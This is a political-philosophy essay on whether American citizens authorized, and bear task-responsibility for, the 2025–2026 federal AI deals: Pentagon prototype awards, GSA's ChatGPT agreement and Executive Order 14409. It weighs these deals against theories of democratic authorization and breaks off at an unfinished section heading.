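# Democratic authorization of government AI deals made with little public debate

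## The deals and the claim that citizens authorized them

Democratic authorization is the relation that makes a state's act count as done on its citizens' authority, so that they share responsibility for it. Political philosophers use the idea to defend making taxpayers pay for their state's wrongs, which can look unfair. When a democracy pays compensation for waging an unjust war, or for polluting a river that runs into a neighboring country, most of its taxpayers had no part in the wrong, and some may have marched against it. But if they authorized the state, it acted for them, and the compensation is theirs to pay. Thomas Hobbes held as early as the seventeenth century that subjects authorize what their sovereign does.

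Since 2025 the United States government has been making deals with frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Officials in a few agencies and the White House settled the terms with little public debate. Polls over the same period show that majorities of Americans want AI development to go more slowly and carefully. If the theory of authorization holds for wars, it may also hold for these deals, in which case people who never heard of them, or who would have objected, are partly responsible for them.

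### Three forms of deal

In a defense prototype agreement, the Pentagon pays a company to build and test something new, then decides whether to buy more of it. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the department, announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, so the four could cost up to $800 million in total, though the ceilings did not commit the Pentagon to spending that much. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out many steps of a task on its own, across "a variety of mission areas", but did not name the areas. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) noted how few specifics there were. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) reported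 that the contracts would last two years. The office made the awards under its own acquisition authority and presented their speed as an achievement.

A government-wide purchasing agreement works more like a catalog. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, settles terms with a seller once, and any agency can then order on those terms. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of its chatbot, for $1 per agency for a year. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the same product had been in the catalog at $191 per user. At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. GSA invited other AI companies to make similar offers, and it says its AI agreements have widened access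 to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The cheap offers are now expiring. The first replacement is a second agreement with OpenAI, which GSA expected to take effect on October 1, 2026. It lasts 27 months and charges agencies for what they use, at a 50% discount. Courts, Congress and state, local and tribal governments can also order under it.

An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch, and it must rest on a statute or the Constitution. It can tell agencies what to buy or test, but it does not itself buy anything. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide at what level a model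 becomes a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get covered models "where appropriate". It disclaims any licensing requirement and depends on appropriations, the laws that allow the executive to spend public money for stated purposes. In the same month, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a presidential memo that called for deeper partnerships between national security agencies and AI companies.

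### The argument in steps

The case for holding citizens responsible runs like this:

1. Citizens share responsibility for what they authorize.
2. The citizens of a democracy authorize what their state does.
3. Government deals with frontier AI companies are among the things a democratic state does.
4. So citizens authorized the deals, and they share responsibility for them and for the risks that the deals help to finance.

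No published work appears to apply these theories directly to AI contracts. The usual test case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Huseby notes in *How Should Citizens’ Collective Liability for State Action be Grounded?* that Anna Stilz and John Parrish, who both defend authorization, discuss the invasion.

The third step is unlikely to be very controversial, and everyday cases support the first. Someone who authorizes her lawyer to sign a lease for her has to pay the rent. The claim that citizens authorize what their state does is more problematic because it has two readings. Citizens may give a general authorization, which lets the state as an institution act within limits without separate approval of each act, or they or their representatives may give a specific authorization to a particular act or policy. Stilz and Parrish hold the general view, and if they are right, it hardly matters that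 nobody asked the public about ChatGPT.

Huseby compares the citizen to someone who hands her savings to an investor. She takes the gains and accepts the losses, including losses on stocks she would never have picked. But if the investor secretly turns to insider trading, she does not have to answer for it just because she is the client, since the investor has exceeded the mandate, the limits within which an agent may act for a principal. An AI contract could resemble the poor stock pick or the insider trading, and the argument in steps succeeds only if the contract resembles the stock pick. Other critics reject the argument at an earlier step. Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, denies that people authorize a protector merely because they are better off with one. If a private agency guarded him well but against his wishes, he would still not have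 authorized anything it did.

The word "responsibility" can sound harsher than most of these writers intend. Stilz distinguishes blame-responsibility, which is being open to moral criticism for an outcome because of one's own fault, from task-responsibility, which is a duty to help repair a harm whether or not one is to blame for it. Suppose a dog snaps a sound leash and digs up a neighbor's flower bed. The owner should replace the plants, but no reasonable neighbor would call her a bad person. If she had left the gate open out of laziness, she would also deserve blame. In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Avia Pasternak argues similarly that most citizens are not to blame for taking part in their state but should still accept a share of the repair. Steinhoff adds that a citizen who is blameless for the original harm can still earn blame later by refusing to do her part in repairing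 it.

So the conclusion of the argument, in its usual form, is that the average American owes something if a contract signed in July 2025 goes badly, not that she did wrong. Her obligation is less obvious than in the case of Iraq, where philosophers ask who should compensate the victims of a war that has already happened. Most of the harm that people fear from frontier AI is still only a risk, so it is hard to say what she should repair.

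The last clause of the argument, about risks that the deals help to finance, needs separate support, because authorizing a purchase is different from authorizing whatever the seller does with the proceeds. A citizen who authorized an agency's use of ChatGPT has not obviously authorized OpenAI's next training run. The link would have to come from something like complicity, which is moral responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, through one's contribution, participation or support. A woman who lends her neighbor a ladder, knowing that he means to climb through somebody's window and steal, is complicit in the burglary even if she stays home. How closely a government contract resembles lending the ladder depends partly on the money involved, which varies widely between deals. An award with a $200 million ceiling can fund real work, while a price of one dollar per agency funds essentially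 none. From the one-dollar agreement, OpenAI gained a federal workforce with access to its product and, a year later, a second agreement under which agencies pay for use. GSA's own account supports reading the first offer as a trial, since its acting acquisition commissioner said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

Citizens could still be liable for what their state does even if the authorization argument failed. Huseby thinks it fails for illegal and unjust wars, but argues that citizens should still pay in those cases, because they are able to and because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to keep their state in check. This argument does not depend on treating the state's act as the citizens' own.

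### Four things that are easy to confuse

Defenders of a government contract may say that it was lawful, that an elected government made it, or that the public likes it. Each of these could be true even if citizens did not authorize the contract.

| | Meaning | What bears on it in the case of an AI deal |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A power that the Constitution or a statute gives an official to do a certain thing | The text of the law, and court rulings on it |
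| Legitimacy | The moral standing of a state to make decisions for the people it governs | Whether the state protects basic rights and gives citizens an equal vote |
| Popular approval | What people favor when someone asks them | Polls |
| Authorization | The relation that makes the state's act count as done on its citizens' authority | Depends on the theory: what citizens need from the state, what they did to influence it, or what they share in |

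A policy can be legal without citizens having authorized it. Before the civil rights legislation of the 1960s, officials in the United States had statutes behind them when they enforced segregation, but Stilz describes the Black citizens whom those statutes kept from voting as victims of the policy rather than people who authorized it. A state that is legitimate on the whole can also act without its citizens' authorization. Huseby, assuming that the Iraq war was illegal and unjust, holds that the state exceeded its mandate by waging it, as the crooked investor did.

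Approval is what people most often mistake for authorization, perhaps because pollsters can measure it. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl give a reason to keep the two apart. They imagine a country that replaces its legislature with an algorithm, supplied by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Everybody might approve of every law, but Lovett and Zuehl argue that the citizens would still have lost something, because the laws would no longer be their doing. They call what is missing joint authorship, which citizens have when intentions they share caused a policy and the policy expresses those intentions. People can also authorize something they don't approve of, as when a client lets an investor choose her stocks and is stuck with one she detests.

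CDAO made a claim about legal authority when it cited its own acquisition authority. The president made the same kind of claim in the opening words of Executive Order 14409, which invoke the president's powers under the Constitution and the laws. Both claims may be correct, but that would establish only legal authority, the first row of the table.

### Two challenges

The challenge from lack of debate concerns how the deals came about. CDAO and GSA announced the agreements only after making them. According to Breaking Defense (2025), a Pentagon task force spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before the defense awards, but this deliberation was internal to the department. Two of the same-day reports on the awards, by Mathews and in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, led with Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, and said little about what the AI agents would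 do. Two headlines are weak evidence about the whole country's attention.

The executive order got more public exposure, though not by design. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that the president signed it less than two weeks after calling off a White House ceremony for a similar order. An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days of access to new models. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the administration dropped a stricter version after industry complaints. Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, which gave the public eleven days to read it before the signing. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to that draft. Companies had evidently given the administration their views before the leak.

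Judging this challenge requires evidence about salience, which is how much attention voters and the news media give an issue and how much it affects votes. A man may resent his mayor's new parking charges but vote for her anyway because he likes what she has done for the schools. Parking has low salience for him, so her victory is almost no evidence of what he thinks of the charges. For the AI deals, the relevant evidence would be whether candidates campaigned on them, whether Congress argued over them, and whether voters had them in mind.

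The challenge from majority opinion relies on surveys of what citizens want, and it is independent of the complaint about debate. A government could skip debate on an agreement that nearly everyone would have welcomed, or push one through after a year of debate while most people remained opposed. The survey evidence also has a gap, because a person who wants AI companies to slow down may not object to a federal clerk using a chatbot.

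The strength of each challenge depends on what authorization requires. If citizens must have influenced a policy before it counts as theirs, it is hard to argue that they authorized a deal they never heard about, whatever they would have thought of it. If the policy must also express what they intend, majority opposition counts heavily against authorization. A defender of general authorization can dismiss both challenges. The investor's client never discussed the stock and would have hated it, but the loss is still hers if the purchase fell within the mandate.

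## Authorizing the state as a whole

Defenders of general authorization think that a citizen can answer for an act of state she opposed, or never heard of, because she authorized the state itself. Among them, Anna Stilz derives this authorization from citizens' rights, and John Parrish derives it from their needs. This difference affects how much it matters that few people knew about an AI deal.

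### Rights that the state exercises for its citizens

Stilz (2011), in *Collective Responsibility and the State*, begins by contrasting states with companies. A shareholder who buys into a company accepts burdens in return for the benefits of membership. Most citizens never made such a bargain with their state, and they would lose a great deal by leaving it. Stilz therefore looks for a tie that holds whether or not a citizen agreed to join, likes the government or identifies with the country. She also worries that if citizens could disown whatever their state did, states would become "responsibility-laundering machines" that do grave harm for which nobody is held liable. Steinhoff answers that a theory that goes too far to prevent this could turn states into "scapegoating machines", which hold people liable for things they are not responsible for. Both worries are reasons to want a theory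 of citizens' responsibility, but neither supports a particular one.

Stilz takes the first part of her answer from Hobbes. On her reading, a sovereign's acts count as its subjects' own because the sovereign exercises rights that belong to them. Similarly, a lease that a lawyer signs for a client binds the client because the lawyer exercised the client's right. This account is hard to apply to an unjust war because nobody has a right to wage one. A state that invades a country without good reason cannot be exercising a right that its citizens lent to it.

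To get around this, Stilz turns to Immanuel Kant, who held that each person has one basic right, an equal right to freedom, meaning independence from other people's arbitrary choices. People disagree about where one person's freedom ends and another's begins. Suppose two neighbors both sincerely believe they own the same strip of land. If each enforces her own opinion, neither securely owns anything. They need a court whose judgment both will accept, even when it puts the boundary in the wrong place. Huseby compares the court to a soccer referee. Two teams can accept the same offside rule and still need someone to decide whether a player was offside, and a referee who sometimes gets it wrong is better for them than none.

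Stilz concludes that anyone who needs a state for this purpose necessarily authorizes it, and that this authorization covers the state's reasonable mistakes. If a government goes to war because it reasonably judges that an evil regime threatens its people with weapons of mass destruction, its citizens are task-responsible for the war even if that judgment was gravely wrong.

To avoid justifying almost any orderly tyranny, Stilz adds a threshold based on hypothetical consent. Kant thought that a person's right to freedom entitles her to obey only those laws to which she could have consented. Actual consent isn't required, but a law that reserved every public office for a few families would fail, because the other families could not reasonably agree to it. Stilz admits that this standard is vague, so she specifies what a state must do to meet it. It must guarantee its citizens personal inviolability,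 basic subsistence and freedom of belief and expression, treat them equally in its system of private rights, and give them a democratic voice and vote. She calls such a state a "democratic legal state" and holds that membership in one is enough to make a citizen task-responsible for what it does.

She considers the 2003 invasion of Iraq arguably a war of aggression, and so illegal under the United Nations Charter. She holds that American and British taxpayers owe a share of the compensation, including those who opposed the war. Although they are not to blame for the invasion, they too need the framework of law that their state provides, and the state took account of their basic interests even as it wronged other people.

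If Stilz is right, low public attention does not release anyone from responsibility for the AI deals. Stilz holds even a citizen who marched against the Iraq war partly liable for it, so it would be odd if an American who had never heard of GSA's agreement with OpenAI had no liability. Polls that show majorities in favor of slower AI development would not release her either, since Stilz does not make authorization depend on agreement. Someone could question whether the United States guarantees everything on the list, particularly basic subsistence, but a failure there would undermine the state's authorization for everything it does, not only its AI contracts.

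### Repainting the house and paying the gambling debts

Stilz sets limits on what a state can do at its citizens' expense. She compares the state to a guardian who manages a ward's affairs. The ward owes for having her house repainted unnecessarily but not for the guardian's gambling debts, even though neither did her any good and she may have objected to both. The difference is that a sensible person could regard repainting as a way to look after a house, while nobody could regard gambling as a way to look after the ward. Similarly, Stilz argues that an authority can make bad mistakes and still bind its citizens, but not when its act could not possibly count as an interpretation of their rights.

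An unpopular but lawful AI contract looks more like the repainting. The public is still bound by it, just as the ward still owes the painter if she hates the color. Government offices buy software all the time, and a defense department has to try out new equipment, some of which will turn out to be useless. If ChatGPT Enterprise did nothing for federal clerks, taxpayers would have bought something they didn't need, at a price of one dollar per agency.

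The guardian's gambling debts fall outside his mandate because he was not managing the ward's affairs when he ran them up, not simply because he took a risk. Guardians can take risks with a ward's money, for example by buying shares. Likewise, a risky AI contract would be within the mandate if officials took the risk for a public purpose, even though people who fear frontier AI may feel that the government is gambling. The contract would resemble the gambling debts if an official awarded it to enrich a friend, or if an agency used the product to violate the rights on Stilz's list, say by having a model pick out people to punish for their political opinions.

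The size of the risk might also matter in an extreme case. A guardian who puts the ward's whole estate into one company's shares has arguably stopped managing it, even if he hopes to make her rich. Some critics of frontier AI believe the stakes are at least that high. But to use this argument against a particular contract, they would have to show that the contract itself significantly increases the danger, which would be difficult for a one-dollar chatbot agreement and not easy for a prototype award.

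The guardian test is harder to apply when the government does not disclose what it is buying. CDAO did not name the "mission areas" its awards would serve, and the term could cover both an AI agent that orders spare parts and one that helps select targets. For Stilz, authorization depends on what the state does, not on what citizens know about it, so a contract can be within the mandate even if nobody outside the Pentagon can check. Citizens could then be task-responsible for something without being able to find out what it was. This follows from her theory, but it is uncomfortable because the theory starts from independence from other people's arbitrary choices.

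### Laws and decrees

Stilz also requires that a state be ruled by laws, not arbitrary decrees. This fits her Kantian starting point, because a person who lives at someone else's discretion is not independent, even if treated kindly. Executive orders may seem to violate this requirement, because one person signs them, no legislature votes on them, and the public saw a draft of Executive Order 14409 only through a leak.

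But a decision that one person makes quickly and privately is arbitrary in the relevant sense only if no law limits what the ruler can do. An executive order needs a legal basis, and courts can strike it down if it has none. Congress can also legislate against it, and the next president can revoke it. In Order 14409, the president mostly tells officials how to use powers that the law already gives them, rather than ruling the public by decree. The order also depends on money that Congress has appropriated.

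The classified parts of the order are harder to defend on this ground. Officials will decide in secret what level of cyber capability makes a model "covered", so developers cannot tell from the rule whether it applies to their products. This matters less if the framework for early access to models is voluntary in practice as well as on paper. If officials found ways to punish developers who declined to take part, those developers would be subject to unpublished criteria applied at the government's discretion, which is close to what Stilz means to exclude.

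Even then, Stilz's requirement applies to the state as a whole. One arbitrary order would not turn the United States into a country ruled by decree. It would be more natural to treat the order like the gambling debts, as an act outside the mandate of a state that still has one. A government that did most of its business through orders with no basis in law would lose the mandate itself, but Stilz's theory does not set the number of orders at which that would happen.

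### Authorization from need

Parrish (2009), in *Collective responsibility and the state*, builds on the political theorist George Klosko's account of why states have authority, which holds that people need collective defense, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic social services to live reasonably comfortable lives, and that only a state can secure them. Parrish argues that we can morally regard people who need these things as authorizing the state that makes them possible. The state is then their agent, and they have a prima facie duty (one that stronger considerations could outweigh) to take responsibility for the consequences of what it does. He calls this "assignment responsibility", which is another name for task-responsibility.

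The duty extends to some consequences of having the kind of state that people need. If they cannot be secure without a central government and an army, they have to accept that the army may involve them in a war. Much the same could be said of military technology, since an army that protects people has to buy equipment, and some of its purchases will be mistakes. Parrish's argument requires only that people need a state that can choose its own tools, not that they need frontier AI in particular.

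Parrish holds that a citizen can free herself completely only by breaking with her state for good. For Parrish, an American who opposed the Iraq war still owes something to the Iraqis as a citizen. A man who wanted his government to join the invasion does not if his country stayed out, although his opinions were worse. But Americans who opposed the war owe less than those who supported it. Huseby notes that Stilz does not address whether opinions affect how much citizens owe, though he sees no reason why she could not make the same distinction.

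It is unclear who would get this discount for the AI deals. Someone who has never heard of an agency's chatbot subscription has neither supported nor opposed it, whatever she tells pollsters about AI companies. The clearest opponents would be the few people who followed the deals closely enough to object to them. This is slightly strange, because a government that kept a deal quiet would prevent most citizens from opposing it and so reducing their share.

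Parrish can also take obscurity into account by relaxing his theory's simplifying assumptions, which include that the state decides through an open public process and that nobody has deceived the public. Citizens' responsibility then grows with the voice they have in the state's decisions and shrinks with the extent to which their leaders manipulate them. He draws the outer limit at "the most extreme and obviously bogus claims of authorization". Americans heard months of public argument before the Iraq war, much of it about weapons that turned out not to exist, but they heard very little argument of any kind about the AI deals. Deception is therefore the main reason to reduce their responsibility for Iraq, while the case for reducing their responsibility for the AI deals has to rest on something else.

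Obscurity may take away citizens' voice, depending on why the deal is obscure. If a town council posts its plans online before it votes, residents who don't read them still have a voice, and Parrish expects citizens to make some effort to inform themselves. Once GSA had announced its one-dollar agreement, anyone who disliked it had about a year to complain before it expired. But nobody could have objected to the defense awards in advance, because CDAO announced them only after making them. Even afterward, a citizen who wanted to object would not have known what the agents were for. She could still vote and write to her representative, but she had no voice in that decision. On Parrish's theory, her share of responsibility for the awards should be somewhat smaller than for a policy the government debated in public.

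The case for treating obscurity as manipulation is weaker, because a manipulator is trying to make people believe or overlook something. Most Americans don't know about GSA's purchasing agreements simply because government purchasing is boring. Officials would be manipulating the public if they described a contract vaguely to keep critics quiet, but vague descriptions of military projects are so common that they prove little about motives. Obscurity alone therefore modestly reduces what citizens owe because they lacked a voice, not because they were manipulated, and it doesn't show that the state acted outside its authority.

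### Acts outside the mandate

Huseby accepts, for the sake of argument, that citizens authorize their state, but argues that Stilz and Parrish make the authorization too broad. Both rely on the relation between a principal and an agent, and Huseby gives two reasons why a principal should not answer for an agent who exceeds the mandate. If principals had to answer for their agents' crimes, hiring an agent would become so risky that people would stop. It would also be wrong to make innocent, well-meaning people answer for someone else's recklessness or malice. He agrees with Parrish that authorization is general, but says it can be general within limits. For war, he thinks the limits include international law and the core principles of just war theory, so he puts the invasion of Iraq outside the mandate.

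Stilz could reply that this puts the limit in the wrong place, because if a state had authority only when it acted justly, each citizen would have to judge whether it had, and people would be back in the dispute over the strip of land. This is a good reply where the law is unclear and reasonable people disagree about it. It is weaker where a government knowingly breaks a clear rule, because citizens then don't need an authority to tell them what happened. Huseby admits that he cannot say exactly where the limits lie, but points out that anyone who thinks the state's authority has limits faces the same problem.

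His objection is weaker for AI contracts than for Iraq. The comparable limits on a purchase would be procurement law, appropriations and constitutional rights. A contract that respects all of them is within the mandate by both Huseby's standard and Stilz's, even if few people have heard of it. If a court found that an agency had no power to sign the contract, Huseby would have a much stronger case that the agency had acted like the investor who turned to insider trading.

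Huseby also questions whether needing a state means authorizing so much of what it does. He compares three situations: having no state, having any state that meets the minimal criteria, and having a decent state, which also sincerely tries to follow international law and the principles of just war. Stilz and Parrish reason that people authorize a minimally acceptable state because they are better off with it than with none. But people would also prefer a decent state to a minimally acceptable one. Huseby argues that if preferring a minimally acceptable state to none helps to establish authorization, this further preference should help to limit it.

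Most people would rather have a state that buys AI systems without asking them than no state at all, but many would prefer one that held a public debate first. That preference alone should not limit what they authorize. Everyone can imagine a state they would like better than their own, perhaps one with lower taxes, and if that were enough to withhold authorization, nobody would authorize anything. Huseby's decent state, by contrast, tries to meet standards that other people are entitled to have it meet. So a critic of the AI deals would need to argue that citizens are entitled to a debate before their government makes deals of this kind. That is hard to believe about an office chatbot, but much easier to believe about a system that helps decide whom the military attacks.

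In *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars*, Begby (2012) argues that Stilz's theory could apply only to acts that are, in legal terms, unjustified but excusable. A man who breaks down his neighbor's door to rescue her from a fire is justified. If there was no fire, but he saw thick smoke and had good reason to think there was one, his act was unjustified but excusable. Begby denies that the invasion of Iraq was excusable in this way, and he doubts that any other case in recorded history fits. He allows that Stilz's argument may be sound in theory, but thinks it applies to almost no actual cases.

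Begby's objection is a serious problem for a theory about wars, which governments seldom start through honest and careful error, but less of a problem for a theory about purchases. Governments often buy things in good faith that turn out not to work or to do unforeseen harm. Huseby similarly allows, in a note, that citizens might still be liable for illegal or unjust acts that their state committed in spotless good faith. An AI contract that went wrong despite real care might be one of the better examples of what Stilz describes. Officials would need to have taken that care, and the Pentagon task force's long study of generative AI before the defense awards is some evidence that they did. If they ignored clear warnings about a system and deployed it anyway, Begby's objection would apply to the contract too.

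### From needing a state to paying for it

Steinhoff says that Stilz relies on an "authorization principle". The principle is roughly that if calm reflection would show me that my basic right is more secure when another party judges and enforces it, then I have necessarily authorized that party, and I am liable for what it does on any reasonable interpretation of my right.

Steinhoff tests the principle on the imaginary Philosopher's Protection Agency, which guards him against his wishes and makes him pay for it. The agency reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbor has bought a gun to kill him, and takes the gun away. It also orders certain philosophers, including him, to carry guns. Under the principle, Steinhoff should help compensate the neighbor and is obliged to carry a gun. He finds the first result counterintuitive and the second absurd. He also doesn't think it would help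 if the agency held elections. A restaurant owner who could vote on which Godfather would extort protection money from him would be choosing the lesser evil, not authorizing the extortion.

In correspondence that Steinhoff quotes, Stilz replied that she uses Hobbes only to explain what authorization is. She said her own view is Kantian: people have a natural duty to comply with a democratic legal state, because they can respect one another's freedom only under a shared system of law. Steinhoff responds by imagining a second agency, which forces him to respect the rights of foreigners and makes similar mistakes at his neighbor's expense. He also doubts that waging an unjust war on people could be a reasonable interpretation of anyone's duties toward them.

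Stilz could give a better reply. The neighbor never accepted the agency's opinion about his gun, and he could hire his own agency to take his side. The two agencies might then fight over the gun, and Kant argued for having a state because it prevents this sort of fight. A state settles disputes for everybody in its territory, including the neighbor. Steinhoff complains that Stilz never explains what is special about states, and this would explain it. It gives people a reason to obey the state and not the agency, but it does not yet give them a reason to pay when the state harms someone.

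Munro (2015), in *Should Citizens Pay for the Costs of Their State’s Unjust Actions?*, argues that Stilz has no good answer to that question. A British citizen may have a duty to obey the law because everyone's rights would be less secure if people stopped obeying it. But if she refused to contribute to reparations for Iraq, the United Kingdom would probably not collapse. Munro concludes that her duty to obey depends on the state's legitimacy, while her duty to pay depends on what justice requires of her. He also asks why a British opponent of the war should have to pay when a German opponent does not, since both have the same general duty to support just institutions. And he thinks hypothetical consent counts against Stilz, because nobody can consent to an unjust war on behalf of its victims, so citizens could not have consented to a law that made them fund one.

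In a related objection, Steinhoff argued that task-responsibility would add to the duty to obey the law only where the state leaves the matter up to its citizens. If citizens of a democratic legal state must obey its laws, they must pay a tax for the benefit of Iraqis whether or not their state ever harmed Iraq, and they must not make such payments if the state forbids them. Stilz replied that if there is no reparations scheme, citizens should campaign for one, or perhaps pay on their own initiative. This may be the most useful version of her theory for AI contracts. Suppose a federal agency's chatbot wrongly told thousands of people that they did not qualify for disability payments, and no law entitled them to compensation. A citizen who had never heard of the chatbot would not have to compensate them herself, but she would have some duty to support a law that did.

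Munro tries to repair the authorization theory before rejecting it. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate when it accords with a constitution whose essentials free and equal citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. In Munro's revised version, a state may make innocent citizens share the cost of an unjust act if the act came from a reasonable interpretation of their rights. An interpretation is reasonable if the state reached it through a procedure it could justify to free and equal citizens. Munro thinks this version still relies on a controversial premise, and that few states, if any, meet its standard of justice.

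The revision matters for the AI deals because it makes how the government reached a decision part of the test. Stilz's original theory places few requirements on that process once a state has passed the threshold. Under Munro's version, a defender of the deals would have to justify letting a few officials settle them. That should be easy for office software, since hardly anyone wants Congress to debate every subscription, and citizens have good reason to leave such choices to professional buyers. It would be harder to justify the same procedure for military AI agents whose uses the government has not disclosed. A citizen who has to share the burden if the agents go wrong could reasonably ask that someone she helped elect examine the plan first.

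## Authorizing a policy by influencing it or taking part

Stilz and Parrish derive authorization from people's rights and needs, so on their theories a citizen can authorize what her state does without doing anything. Other philosophers require an actual link between the citizen and the policy, such as having helped to cause it, voted for the person who signed it, or knowingly taken part in the state that carried it out. These philosophers disagree about which link matters, and their views imply very different conclusions about whether citizens authorized the AI deals.

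### Joint intentions

Lovett and Zuehl developed their account of joint authorship to explain why self-government is valuable, and they do not use it to decide who should pay for a state's wrongs. Someone could owe money for a policy she did not author. Still, authorship is a natural way to understand what would make a policy the citizens' own doing, and the account is precise enough to help judge whether citizens authored a particular contract.

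They begin with private life. A woman who chose to become a nurse is the author of her career. If a lottery had made her a nurse she would not be, even if she loved the job, because approving of something is different from bringing it about. Politics is harder, since no ordinary citizen brings about a law by herself. Lovett and Zuehl answer that people can author something together when it expresses a joint intention. Adapting the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, they hold that a group has a joint intention to do something when:

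- each member aims at the group's doing it;
- each member has a plan to contribute, and these plans are compatible;
- the members are mutually responsive, meaning that most of them will carry out their plans just in case they think enough others will do the same.

Suppose a couple want to paint their house blue together. She plans to paint the front and back, he plans to paint the sides, and neither will start if the other backs out. If they go ahead, they are joint authors of the color, although neither controlled it alone.

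The joint intention must also cause the result in the normal way. If a neighbor secretly paid decorators to paint the house blue while the couple were on vacation, they would come home to the color they had intended but would not have authored it. It is also not enough that people would have supported a policy under better conditions. Lovett and Zuehl make this point against lottocracy, a system in which citizens picked by lottery make the laws. What the rest of the public actually wants would have no influence on the law, even if, as defenders of lottocracy can argue, the public would agree with these lawmakers if it knew as much as they do.

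Lovett and Zuehl think that a vote for the winner is one of many partial causes of the victory, even though one vote almost never decides an election. They also deny that sharing an intention with millions of people dilutes anyone's authorship. In their view, authorship depends on how much influence the shared intention has, and it may have a lot because so many people share it.

They illustrate this with Social Security, the American public pension program. Suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create such a program together with other Democrats. Because of this aim, they planned to vote for Franklin Roosevelt and were ready to do so if they thought enough others might. They would then have a joint intention. Suppose also that this intention led to Roosevelt's election that year and to large Democratic majorities in Congress in 1934, which led to the program's creation in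 1935. The voters who shared the intention would be joint authors of Social Security.

### The defense awards in the same steps

The Pentagon's July 2025 awards to four AI companies do badly on this test. A large group of voters in the 2024 election would be joint authors of the awards only if they had aimed at something like the Pentagon hiring frontier AI companies to build agents. They could not have had these particular awards in mind, because CDAO announced them eight months after the vote.

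Voters who did not have the aim also had no plan to contribute to it. A man who voted for the president because of grocery prices planned to bring those prices down, and he may have been more willing to carry out that plan because he expected millions of others to do the same. The imagined Democrats of 1932, by contrast, planned to vote for Roosevelt because they wanted the pensions.

The awards come closest to meeting the causation test, because voters helped cause them by choosing the president whose administration made them. But helping to cause something doesn't make a person its author. A man who plants a hedge for privacy helps cause the sparrow's nest later built in it, but we wouldn't call him the nest's author. Voters are in a similar position, since their votes expressed intentions about things other than the awards.

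Lovett and Zuehl think people can author an outcome without choosing the policies that lead to it. If millions of voters jointly intend to elect whichever party will do most for the economy, and it grows as a result, they are joint authors of the growth. So if the AI deals make the country richer, some voters may be joint authors of its wealth. Those voters would have left the means, including the deals, to the government.

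Voters who did care about military AI may not have had much choice. Lovett and Zuehl think authorship suffers when people's options are too alike or when every choice would have led to the same result. In one of their examples, a country elects a right-wing party, but if it had elected the Communists, a foreign power would have staged a coup and installed the right-wing party. The Pentagon task force that studied generative AI for almost 18 months before the awards must have started by early 2024, under the previous administration, so the department might well have hired AI companies whoever won the election.

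The case that voters authorized Executive Order 14409 is slightly stronger. In the eleven days between the leak of a draft and the signing, people had time to decide what they wanted and write to their representatives, but not to act on it in an election. AI companies more plausibly authored the order than voters did, because the administration dropped a stricter version after the companies complained.

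### National defense as a general policy

Citizens might still have authored something broader that includes the deals. Lovett and Zuehl developed this idea to address the worry that, on their account, people who lose a vote gain nothing from self-government. They reply that today's losers have often won before, and that many of the policies they won are still in force. Losers can also author the general character of a policy while disagreeing with its details. Britons may argue about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service, but all who agree that it should exist can be joint authors of its existence.

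Presumably nearly all Americans want a national defense, and most would like government offices to have modern tools. A defender of the AI deals could say that these are the general policies and that the deals are details, like the extra £10 billion.

This helps the defender less than it seems to. For Lovett and Zuehl, someone who wanted to spend £190 billion is an author of the health service, but only the people who got their way are authors of the £200 billion budget. Similarly, an American who wants a strong defense may be an author of the defense department's existence without being an author of any contract it signs. Almost everyone can share the goal of "national defense" because it is general enough to leave open whether to buy frontier AI at all.

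The defender needs a more specific description, such as "a military that uses the most capable AI", but fewer people will share an intention to have that. Lawford-Smith raises this problem in *Not in their name* for any attempt to explain a state's actions by what its citizens jointly accept. Citizens may be jointly committed to the rule of law or to democratic government, but the more specific the commitment, the less plausible it is that they all share it.

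It is also unclear whether every deal is a detail of a familiar policy. If a town agrees to have a fire department, the color of the trucks is a detail, but storing explosives for a mining company in the station would be a new policy. The chatbot agreement seems to be a detail, since offices have always bought things to write with. The defense awards are harder to classify. They pay for a tool for the Pentagon, but they may also help companies develop a technology that many people want developed more slowly. Wanting a strong defense might include an intention to buy the tool, but hardly an intention to speed up the industry.

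Another possibility is that citizens author the decision procedure. Lovett and Zuehl suggest in a note that people who dislike a decision may still jointly author the fact that their country decides such things democratically, though they add that this falls far short of authoring their political affairs. They also describe a small society whose elders rule only as long as the people want them to. The people author the elders' rule, but they do not author the elders' policies unless they determine what the elders do. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, takes the same view of the US Federal Reserve. The interest rates it sets express its will, not the public's. By the same reasoning, what GSA and CDAO buy expresses those offices' will, even though Americans may be happy for professionals there to handle the government's purchasing.

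### How much voters know

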